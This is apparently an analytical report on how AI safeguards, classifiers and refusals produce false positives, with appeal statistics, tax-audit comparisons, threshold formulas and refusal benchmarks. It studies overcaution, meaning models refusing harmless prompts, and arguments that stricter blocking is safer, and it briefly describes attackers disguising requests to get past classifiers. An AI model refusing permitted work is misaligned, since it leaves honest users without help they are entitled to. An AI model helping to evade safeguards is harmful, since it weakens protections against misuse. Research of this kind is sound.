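These counts end with the alert or the official response, so we can't tell from them whether pupils began to censor themselves. But pupils have an obvious incentive to do so. A pupil whose story got her called to the principal's office can write a tamer one next time, and a pupil who wants help can avoid saying so on a school laptop. The second outcome would be worse, because the software exists to find that pupil. Pupils also have a privacy reason to write less. Newsday reports that journalists investigating the software accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which had been stored without a password.

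Pupils can't cancel a school account, but a group of student journalists and artists sued the Lawrence district over its monitoring software, Gaggle. The software had flagged one of them, Natasha Torkzaban, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district stopped using Gaggle and asked the judge to dismiss the case partly for that reason. According to Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, the district didn't tell the court that it had switched to a similar product from another company.

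### When an AI company reports a user

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The post doesn't break the figure down, so we can't tell how many of the referred users were dangerous.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. They pass the most serious cases to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Human review should remove many of the false positives that a classifier would produce on its own. But OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. Flexible criteria make it easier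 to catch a careful attacker, but they also increase the risk of misreading a novelist or someone venting about an ex-husband.

OpenAI may also alert people close to the user. It can notify a teenager's parents about possible acute distress, and adults can name a trusted contact. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature*, found the trusted contact feature hard to locate, so mistaken alerts to these contacts may be rare because few people have set it up. A mistaken alert could still do harm, since a friend or parent would hear that the user might be suicidal.

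A brief search found no 2026 case in which an AI company mistakenly reported someone to the police or alerted an emergency contact. That is weak evidence that none happened, because police officers who visit someone and find nothing wrong have no reason to announce it, and the person may never learn that a chatbot company contacted the police.

Reports of child abuse material are far more common. OpenAI made 126,597 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the detection method for most of them. Hash matching, which compares a file with known abuse images, produced 12,614. Another 2,018, about 13%, came from a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet catalogued. The fathers' photos were new, so of these two methods only the classifier could repeat Google's mistake.

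### What appeals can and cannot count

An appeal can undo a mistake, and appeals are one of the few ways outsiders learn that mistakes happen. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and later editions of the company's transparency page, including *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that quotes the same page. The last two columns are calculated by division.

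| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The bans may have become less accurate, the reviewers may have become more lenient, or the mix of reasons for bans may have changed. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to dangerous requests, such as signing up from a country it doesn't serve, and it doesn't break these totals down by reason.

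The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans, but that isn't the error rate. Suppose that *W* accounts were wrongly banned, that a share *a* of their owners appealed, and that a share *s* of those appeals succeeded. If Anthropic never reinstated anyone who deserved the ban, the number of reversals *R* would be:

$$R = W \times a \times s \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{R}{a\,s}$$

The published figures fit a wide range of totals for wrongful bans, depending on how many wrongly banned people appealed and won. If all of them did, there were 42,000 wrongful bans. If half appealed and 80% of those won, there were 105,000. If they appealed at the same 3.5% rate as everyone else and always won, there were 1.2 million, or more than a tenth of all bans.

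The last estimate is probably too high in one respect, because someone who runs a thousand spam accounts has little reason to appeal for each one, while a paying customer has a strong reason to appeal. But it also assumes that every deserving appeal succeeds, and the fathers' and Hanson's didn't. People with good grounds may not appeal at all if they expect to lose or find it easier to open a new account. Appeal rates can be low outside technology companies too. Only about 2% of audited US taxpayers formally contest the result.

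A low reversal rate could therefore mean either that the bans were accurate or that whoever handled the appeals repeated the original mistake, a particular risk when similar software makes both decisions. Anthropic could find out which by having people review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

Reversals can also be mistakes. In a California lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A human team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, even though she says his chats named people he was targeting. If these allegations are true, OpenAI's reversal count includes an account that was correctly flagged.

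The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their moderation and how they handle complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, and part of it is about links to illegal material that Anthropic and its search provider blocked. Its figures aren't comparable with the worldwide totals for banned accounts. Reversal rates for social media posts would be even harder to compare with those totals, because losing an account matters much more to people than losing a single post.

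A wrongful ban from Anthropic is less damaging than Mark's in one respect. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that people banned under its usage policy can still log in to export their data, so they can keep their past conversations.

### Tax audits that found nothing

Tax audits produce an official finding that separates people who had apparently done nothing wrong from the rest, which the studies of chatbots and social media lack. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,453 self-employed Americans whose 2007 tax returns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited. The IRS gives every return a risk score, much as a classifier does, and mostly audits returns that look suspicious, so it hadn't chosen these people at random.

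The researchers used matching, as Kireyev did with refused prompts. They drew on 6,922 unaudited taxpayers and matched them to the audited ones by risk score, earlier income, profitability and other details. For *N* audited people, the estimated effect is the average difference between how much each person's declared income changed and how much it changed among their matches:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{audited}}\left(\Delta Y_{\text{audited}} - \Delta Y_{\text{matched}}\right)$$

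People who had to pay extra tax after the audit declared about 64% more income than their matches the following year, and 44% more after three years. Those who didn't have to pay extra declared about 15% less after one year and 21% less after three. The 15% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 30%, but the direction was the same under all four matching methods. Beer and colleagues also cite a British study of random audits that found the same contrast.

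This result has at least three possible explanations other than false accusations making honest people cheat. Some of those whom the IRS found compliant were evaders who got away with it, and they may have learned that auditors miss things. Others may have assumed that a second audit was unlikely so soon after the first. Tax researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who shelter in a fresh crater because they expect no other shell to land there. The compliant group also included anyone whose tax bill the audit had reduced, and people who learn that they have been overpaying will honestly declare less next time.

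A later study by some of the same researchers, *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025), compared in-person audits with audits by post among about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. When an in-person audit began before people had filed their next return, they reported 42% more tax on average over the next two years. An audit by post at the same stage lowered reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. The study averages over everyone the IRS audited, guilty or not, so it can't be used to check the earlier result directly.

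### Does unfair treatment explain it?

Beer and colleagues suggest in the 2019 paper that an audit which seems disproportionate may destroy trust and therefore the willingness to pay. This resembles procedural justice theory, which the psychologist Tom Tyler developed through research on the police and the courts. According to the theory, people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as whether they win. They judge the authority by whether it listened to them, applied its rules evenly, treated them with respect and seemed to mean well. People who think it did regard it as legitimate and tend to obey even when they lose and nobody is watching, while those who think it didn't obey only when they expect to be caught disobeying.

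The theory fits an innocent taxpayer fairly well. She has spent months, unpaid, finding receipts for an agency that suspected her. If she is self-employed, she can also easily hide cash income, so the IRS depends on her goodwill more than on an employee's. But neither tax study included a question about whether people felt fairly treated. The result of the postal audits is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If impersonal letters caused resentment, late ones should have done so too, yet people who got a letter after filing their next return reported 26% more tax on the return after that. The researchers don't know why the timing mattered so much.

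Evidence from online communities offers some support. When moderators shortened Wikipedia editors' blocks, those editors reoffended less than others, as the section on evasion and obedience described, although they may have been more cooperative to begin with. The platform safety specialists Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues argue in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that unexplained penalties make users resentful because they feel powerless against a faceless bureaucracy. This is professional opinion rather than measurement, but it closely fits the experience of Ault, who had no human to talk to and no rule to dispute.

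Resentment would probably show up differently with AI. A taxpayer who feels wronged can profit by declaring less income, but a wrongly accused biologist gains nothing by building a weapon. She is more likely to lie about small things. If she explains her research honestly and gets a warning anyway, she may claim next time to be a student revising for an exam. That would matter to a developer that relies on what users say about their purpose, as the IRS relies on what taxpayers say about their income.

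The comparison with tax audits works best for warnings, short suspensions and the tighter limits that OpenAI places on users it has flagged as potentially high risk, because those people remain customers and their behavior can still improve or worsen. Someone with a permanent ban can only misbehave under a new account or at another company, where the first company won't see it. An innocent taxpayer also eventually learns that the IRS found nothing, while a chatbot user whose harmless question triggered a warning may never hear that anyone has changed their mind. On Tyler's account, that should make her trust the company less, although a warning takes only seconds to read, while an audit can take months.

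Anthropic could look for the effect by comparing how people whose accounts it reinstated in early 2026 used Claude before the ban and afterwards. This would probably understate the resentment, since it would include only people who thought an appeal was worth trying and whose appeals succeeded.

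## How should these costs enter the choice of threshold?

A safeguard should block a request when the expected harm of allowing it exceeds the expected harm of blocking it. The threshold is the probability of misuse above which this is true. Counting how people react to wrongful blocks raises it, by a factor of about 25 on one plausible set of numbers. If the worst misuse would be a catastrophe, the threshold stays close to zero however users react, unless wrongful blocks can also help cause catastrophes.

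### The basic rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the standard rule for decisions in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C* the cost of blocking a harmless request, and *H* the harm that blocking a harmful one prevents. Blocking costs something only if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Allowing the request has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking is the better choice when

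$$(1-p)\,C < p\,H \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Only the ratio of *H* to *C* matters, so a developer has to decide how many harmless requests it would block to stop one harmful one, but it doesn't have to put a dollar value on either mistake. If the answer is 99, the threshold is 1%, and 99 in 100 of the requests that only just reach it will be harmless. Low precision by itself therefore doesn't show that a safeguard is too strict.

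The threshold should also vary with the stakes. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a genuine purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, while approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, a $100 purchase above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase above about 4%. By the same logic, the threshold for refusing a question about picking locks should be much higher than for one about growing a pathogen.

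The rule needs real probabilities, and a classifier's scores often aren't. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A score of 99% then means 99% only if half of all real requests are harmful. Elkan derived a correction for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a request is harmful divided by the chance that it isn't. With *b* for the base rate in training and *b′* for the base rate in use:

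$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds in training} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

If 1 in 10,000 real requests is harmful, a request scored at 99% has just under a 1% chance of being harmful, and one scored at 50% has a 0.01% chance.

Probabilities this small are hard to check. To find ten harmful requests among those with a true probability of 0.01%, reviewers would have to read about 100,000. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a method that works without accurate probabilities, as long as the classifier ranks requests in the right order. The developer tries different cut-offs on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. Calculating that cost still requires a value for *H* relative to *C*.

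Developers can also choose a threshold without stating a ratio of *H* to *C*, by fixing the share of conversations that a classifier flags. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, then measured how well it resisted attack. Fixing the share still implies some ratio, but nobody has to defend it.

### What spam filters did with the rule

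*Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a 2000 paper by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, assigned a cost of 1 to each spam message that got through. The cost of blocking a genuine message depended on what happened to it next.

| What happens to flagged mail | Cost of flagging a genuine message | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes it | 999 | 0.999 |
| The filter returns it, and the sender can send it again to a private address | 9 | 0.9 |
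| It stays in the inbox with a label | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second case, the sender also had to answer a simple riddle, such as naming the capital of France, to keep out automated spam. The cost of 9 reflects that resending a message takes more work than deleting spam. All three costs were judgments about what users would find reasonable, not measurements.

*An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, a companion paper by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, shows how much these judgments matter. It tested filters on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. At the strictest setting, one version caught about 74% of the spam and, judging by the published percentages, wrongly blocked two genuine messages. Blocking a genuine message was counted as 999 times as bad as missing a spam message, so those two mistakes made the filter more than four times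 as bad as no filter. When blocking a genuine message was counted as only 9 times as bad, another version that also blocked about two genuine messages was only a quarter as bad as no filter.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was "not safe enough to use" if it deleted mail, but was worth having if senders could try again. One version made no mistakes at the strictest setting, but only with an exact vocabulary size that they doubted anyone could find in practice.

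AI safeguards also take very different actions on what they flag, so each action should have its own threshold on the same score. Wrongly sending a question to a weaker model does little harm compared with wrongly reporting someone to the police, so a threshold shared by both would be wrong for at least one of them. AI thresholds also tend to be much lower than those for spam. A spam filter should delete only messages that are almost certainly spam, because a missed one wastes just a few seconds. Missing a request for help with a weapon could lead to deaths, which can justify blocking on slight suspicion.

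### Adding people's reactions

Elkan's *C* can include more than the minute a user wastes on a refused question. To that immediate cost, *C*₀, a developer can add the expected cost of lost use, of moves to less safe tools, of learned evasion and of lost trust. *H* needs a correction too, because a blocked misuser may get the same help elsewhere. If substitution restores a share *s* of the harm, the block prevents only (1 − *s*)*H*. The rule becomes:

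$$p > \frac{C}{C+(1-s)H}, \qquad C = C_0 + C_{\text{use}} + C_{\text{move}} + C_{\text{evasion}} + C_{\text{trust}}$$

If *C* = 1 and *H* = 10,000, the threshold is 0.01% when we ignore everyone's reactions. If reactions raise *C* to 5 and substitution restores 80% of the harm, a block prevents 2,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, and the threshold rises to 5/2,005, or about 0.25%. This is about 25 times as high, because each change raises the threshold by a factor of about five.

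If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a safeguard with a threshold of 0.01% blocks any request that is at least as suspicious as the average one. At 0.25%, it blocks a request only if the request's features are at least about 25 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

This can reverse the choice between two settings of the same safeguard. Suppose a strict setting catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones, as in the worked example near the start, while a lenient setting catches 90% and flags 0.1%. The table gives the total cost of each setting's mistakes over a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

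| Assumptions | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1, *H* = 10,000, no substitution | 55,000 | 101,000 |
| *C* = 5, *H* = 10,000, *s* = 0.8 | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| *C* = 5, *H* = 1 billion, *s* = 0.8 | 1 billion | 2 billion |

The lenient setting misses five more harmful requests but wrongly blocks about 4,000 fewer harmless ones. It is the better choice if a missed harmful request does less than 800 times as much damage as a wrongful block.

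These totals are for society as a whole, and a company's own totals can differ. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that cares about its profit and only part of the harm its model does to others. If a company would bear 1% of a harm of 10,000, its own best threshold is about 1%, a hundred times higher than society's. A company's threshold can also end up lower than society's. June's export controls on Fable 5, for example, gave Anthropic a reason to fear misses more than their actual damage warranted.

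Lost customers also need to be counted carefully. When a subscriber moves to a competitor, the first company loses a customer, but society loses only the difference in value between the two products, plus any extra risk from the new tool.

### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

| Term | Best evidence so far | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost, *C*₀ | Votes and ratings show that people strongly dislike refusals | What a refusal costs them in time or money |
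| Lost use | Kireyev's estimates of how many users send no further message | How many cancel, and the effect of wrongful refusals alone |
| Moves to less safe tools | A few teams' own accounts | How often it happens and how much danger it adds |
| Learned evasion | Counts of retries and jailbreak attempts | Whether wrongful refusals cause any lasting evasion |
| Lost trust | Experiments lasting a single session | Any lasting effect, and what it costs |
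| Harm prevented, *H* | Developers' tests of what a model can do | How likely misuse is to succeed, and how bad it would be |
| Substitution, *s* | Tests of whether weaker models can match particular results | The overall share, for any kind of misuse |
| Base rate | No published estimate | Nearly everything |

The values *C* = 5 and *s* = 0.8 are therefore illustrations. There is decent evidence that reactions make *C* larger than the immediate cost, since some people leave and some switch, but no evidence that it is five times as large, rather than 1.2 or 50 times.

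The threshold becomes much more sensitive to *s* as *s* approaches 1. Raising *s* from 0 to 0.5 only doubles the threshold, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.98 multiplies the threshold by ten. A developer improving its estimate of just one of these terms would probably learn most from *s*, at least for the kinds of misuse that other tools already support.

### When the worst harm is a catastrophe

If *H* is a billion, the threshold without any reactions is one in a billion. With *C* = 5 and *s* = 0.8, it rises by the same factor of 25, but only to one in 40 million. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a request would have to look 4,000 times more typical of harmless users than of harmful ones before the safeguard let it through. Few questions about viruses could meet that standard, so applying the rule would lead to something like Fable 5's original block on almost all biology.

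Uncertainty about *H* makes this worse. If a developer thinks there is a 99% chance that *H* is 10,000 and a 1% chance that it is a billion, the average is about 10 million, and with *C* = 1 the threshold is one in 10 million. Nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely disaster, so the threshold stays strict even if the developer doubts that the disaster would happen.

But *H* is the harm that one block prevents, which is much less than the damage a successful attack would do. Someone who asks a harmful question about a pathogen may lack the laboratory, skill or patience to use the answer. If allowing such a question would lead to a billion units of damage only once in 100,000 times, *H* is back to 10,000. Two people can agree on how terrible an engineered epidemic would be and still disagree by a factor of thousands about *H*, because they disagree about how much one answer contributes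 to it.

### Where the two camps part

The case for strict safeguards is strongest where a model can do something no other tool can. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could give an attacker biological capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, *s* is close to zero for those capabilities and *H* could be enormous. A wrongly blocked biologist only gets a weaker answer, so even large errors in estimating *C* barely matter.

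In this field, it is also hard to tell from the text of a request whether its purpose is good or bad. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. People in such programmes would know how to make a request look like ordinary research, so looking innocent can't lower *p* very much.

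This argument weakens as other tools catch up. Anthropic makes this point in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, with the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would get a severe rating. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in both cases, but *H* has dropped to almost nothing. A threshold that was right at a model's launch can therefore be far too strict a year later.

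The best argument against strict safeguards depends on who can find a substitute. A rival tool that lets a misuser do the harm anyway also gives an honest user her answer. Suppose that only the immediate cost matters and that substitution removes 80% of both that cost and the preventable harm. *C* falls from 1 to 0.2, the preventable harm falls from 10,000 to 2,000, and the threshold returns to 0.01%. Substitution justifies a higher threshold only if it helps misusers more than it helps everyone else.

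Commey argues that it may well do so. A government agency or a criminal group can steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one, while a volunteer who maintains a piece of public software often can't. In the model, adversaries and defenders who lack access each find a substitute after a random delay. The chance that group *i* is still without one after *t* years is

$$e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

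where *λ* is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for well-resourced adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, 39% of those adversaries would still lack the capability, compared with 50% of the defenders. Opening access at that point would help more defenders than adversaries.

Commey chose these rates for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The model is about releasing downloadable AI models, not refusals, although a refusal also withholds a capability. It also includes a third group, opportunists, who have almost no access to substitutes and would gain nearly the full benefit of an open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly expects that many users will lack the skill or motivation to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model,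 while highly motivated attackers remain a concern. The value of *s* therefore depends on the user. It may be near 1 for a well-funded group and near 0 for an impulsive teenager, so a developer has to know which of them worries it more.

In Commey's full model, which also includes irreversible harm, each of four policies from tight control to unrestricted release comes out best under some assumptions. How often each one does depends heavily on the ranges Commey allowed for the inputs, and Commey doesn't claim that release is generally better.

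The third disagreement is about whether wrongful blocks are themselves dangerous. A blocked shopping list endangers nobody, but a blocked incident responder, like those at Hugging Face, may leave an attacker inside a network for longer. Suppose a wrongful block has a chance *r* of causing a harm as large as the one a rightful block prevents. Then *C* is at least *rH*. If everything else in *C* is small by comparison and *s* is zero, *H* cancels out:

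$$\frac{rH}{rH+H} = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

If *r* is 1 in 10,000, the threshold is about 0.01% whether *H* is ten thousand or a billion. This is the only kind of wrongful-block cost that grows with the size of the catastrophe, so no other kind can keep the threshold well above zero when the worst harm is enormous.

In cybersecurity, *r* could be substantial. Anthropic notes that security experts have long believed defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly. In biology, it is harder to see how a single wrongful block could contribute to an epidemic, though blocking a whole field of vaccine researchers for a year might. Software companies can also fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that fast. Strict safeguards are therefore easier to justify for virology than for finding bugs, and the two camps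 may disagree largely because they have different fields in mind.

### Do safer models have to refuse more?

Raising the threshold makes a given classifier block fewer harmless requests but let through more harmful ones. A better classifier can reduce both errors, so the models that refuse the most harmless requests aren't necessarily the safest.

Text models that refuse more harmless prompts apparently don't produce less harmful content. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks and found almost no correlation between the two rates (*r* = −0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and gave harmful replies to 0.3% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful replies to 0.16% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused almost nothing and gave harmful replies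 30% of the time. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, refusing 41% of harmless prompts and giving harmful replies to 12% of toxic ones.

Several models produced almost no harmful replies, which leaves little variation for detecting a correlation. The two AI judges in the study also agreed much less about which replies were harmful than about which were refusals. Still, Qwen did well on both harmfulness and refusals, much as Grok 4.20 did in the protein-design benchmark.

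Image generators showed the opposite pattern. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems on 1,800 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. The systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two of the five systems were versions of DALL-E 3. On harmless prompts about individual people's privacy, the one in ChatGPT refused 88% and the one for software developers refused 7.5%. A gap that large between two versions of one product suggests that the image systems varied mainly in how strictly their makers had set them, while the text models also varied in how well they could tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

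It is harder to do well on both measures when prompts are more specialised. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, found no model that scored below 15% on harmful compliance while refusing fewer than 2% of harmless prompts. The open-weight models tended to refuse less and comply more.

None of these benchmarks tested a single safeguard at different thresholds. To find out how many more harmful requests a looser threshold would let through, a developer has to run its own classifier at several thresholds on the same requests, including disguised ones, which Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out.

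### Users who leave and misusers who adapt

The rule treats the mix of users as fixed, but a safeguard changes it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a system whose users leave when it serves them badly. If *N* is the number of users in a group, *ν* the share who stay given the group's error rate *R*, and *β* the number of newcomers, then

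$$N_{t+1} = N_t\,\nu(R_t) + \beta$$

The developer retrains the system on the users who remain. A group that shrinks has less influence on training, so the system works less well for it and more of its members leave. In one simulation, two groups began at equal size and the system was similarly accurate for both, but small random differences grew until, after 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from one group.

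Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) proved in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that, under fairly mild conditions, once a group's share of users starts to fall, it will keep falling. Giving every group the same false positive rate doesn't necessarily prevent this. If people leave for another reason, such as the system's overall error rate, the gap between groups can still widen.

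AI safeguards fit these models only partly. Anthropic trained its constitutional classifiers largely on machine-written examples, which departing users wouldn't distort much. But the base rate of misuse can still shift. Suppose 10,000 honest biologists and 10 misusers ask about viruses. If half of the biologists leave and all of the misusers stay, the share of misusers roughly doubles, and so does the true probability that any given virus question is harmful. A developer that updated its estimates and kept the same threshold would then block more of the remaining biologists. If misusers leave faster than biologists, that probability falls and the safeguard can block fewer questions.

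A safeguard can also look better than it is when users leave. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve when a badly served group shrinks. Suppose biologists send 1% of all harmless requests and have 30% of them blocked, while everyone else has 0.03% blocked. The overall false positive rate is 0.33%. If half of the biologists leave, it falls to 0.18%, which a developer could report as progress even though nobody is treated better.

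How many users leave also depends on what rival companies do. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) uses a theoretical model of social media to show that a platform can use its moderation policy to beat a rival with better personalisation. Depending on what users want, a dominant platform may be able to set almost any rules without losing users, or may be vulnerable whatever rules it sets. For an AI company, *C* may similarly rise sharply when a competitor loosens its safeguards, even if the company's own safeguards haven't changed.

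Misusers also react to the threshold, and a looser safeguard attracts some who wouldn't have bothered with a stricter one. Similarly, there are more of Commey's opportunists when access gets easier. A base rate of misuse measured under a strict safeguard therefore underestimates the rate under a lenient one.

Other misusers disguise their requests, which, like switching tools, restores some but not all of the harm. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a graduate-level science test using each of two disguises that attackers had developed. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguard may therefore receive much worse help, though better disguises may be possible, since one of these lowered the score less than the other.

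### Costs that fall on a few people

Elkan's rule adds up costs regardless of who bears them, so blocking 5,000 people once counts the same as blocking one person 5,000 times. More users leave as chatbot failures repeat, which suggests that each further block hurts more than the last. If so, *C* should be higher for people the safeguard has already blocked. A developer that uses an average *C* will then underestimate the total cost, because false positives cluster in a few professions and subjects.

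Some wrongful refusals cluster around identity rather than profession. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. The same audit found weaker protection against attacks on disabled people, so the groups that face the most wrongful refusals aren't necessarily the best protected.

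A developer could give extra weight to whichever group fares worst. Hashimoto and colleagues did this without knowing who belongs to which group, by training the system to do well on the requests it handles worst. In a test with an autocomplete tool, their method made minority users more satisfied. Applied to safeguards, it would favour looser treatment of the subjects in which honest specialists are blocked most often. In some of those subjects, such as virology, missing a malicious request could also do the most harm. Raising the threshold there would block fewer vaccine researchers, but it would also let through malicious users who can write like them.

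## What can a developer do besides moving the threshold?

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A developer can also make each false positive less disruptive for the user, build a classifier that makes fewer errors of both kinds, or take account of who is asking. The last approach has produced the largest published improvement. On OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, a standard model completed 1.5% of them, while a specialised model for approved users completed 95.0%. However, independent researchers can't apply for that model.

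### Making a false positive cost less

When a flagged request falls back to a weaker model, an honest user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. That difference is very small for a question about lab results but large for designing an enzyme. The weaker model also has safeguards, so it may refuse the request too. Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity requests from its Fable models to the older Opus 4.8, which wrongly refused some harmless work in the *BioFirewall* test. None of the studies of departing users covered fallback, so how many users stay because of it is unknown.

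A developer can also have the model answer part of the question. OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

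Their alternative, safe completion, grades the reply instead of the user's intent. During training, each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety:

$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

A complete answer with a safety score of 0.3 can score at most 0.3 overall. A general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety scores 0.6 overall, so the model learns to give the overview. A refusal can also score well if it includes an explanation and a useful suggestion.

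Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5, which had the new training. Safe completion made replies to dual-use requests safer and the remaining failures less severe, and it increased helpfulness. But they averaged helpfulness only over replies that counted as safe. A detailed answer that o3 gave an honest specialist didn't count in its favour if it broke the policy, so the test may overstate what such specialists gained.

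The fireworks example suggests that some of them lost out. GPT-5 withheld the figures that o3 had supplied and instead offered safety standards and a template without numbers, so a licensed technician who worded the question neutrally was better off with o3. GPT-5's answer did at least make clear what it left out, unlike the vague partial help that Zheng and colleagues tested. A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal but steers its text towards explanations and alternatives.

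Email providers and banks reduce the harm from mistakes by letting customers correct them. Email providers put suspected spam in a separate folder, where the recipient can still find a genuine message, although she may find it too late or never look. A bank that doubts a purchase can send an alert to the cardholder's phone and let the payment through if she confirms it, but this doesn't work for a traveller whose phone has no signal.

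Both methods rely on the person the check protects. An AI company could ask a chatbot user for confirmation when it suspects someone else is using her account, though asking her whether she means well wouldn't work. If Meta had sent an alert to Athenia Rodney's phone, it might have learned that hackers were in her account before it accused her of anything.

Milder responses give a developer a reason to lower the threshold and flag more harmless requests. In the threshold rule from the previous section, suppose fallback reduces the harm of a false positive from 1 to 0.2, while the harm that a block prevents stays at 10,000. The best threshold then falls from 0.01% to 0.002%. Fable 5 launched with this combination of a mild response and a very wide safety margin. A biologist who prefers one fallback to one refusal may not accept fifty fallbacks to avoid that refusal.

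### Making fewer mistakes

Anthropic's two-stage classifier, described near the start, sent about 5.5% of queries from a lightweight first check to a second one that uses more compute, and flagged 0.05% of queries overall. The second check therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 queries it received. Because it runs on only about one query in 18, the developer can use a larger classifier there, and larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions.

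This design's weakness is that the second stage can't catch harmful requests that the first one misses. If the two stages catch 98% and 97% of the harmful requests that reach them, together they catch only 95%. The design also does little for people whose work both stages mistake for something dangerous. A better second check will probably clear a shopping list that a crude first check flagged, but it may well flag a virologist's question too.

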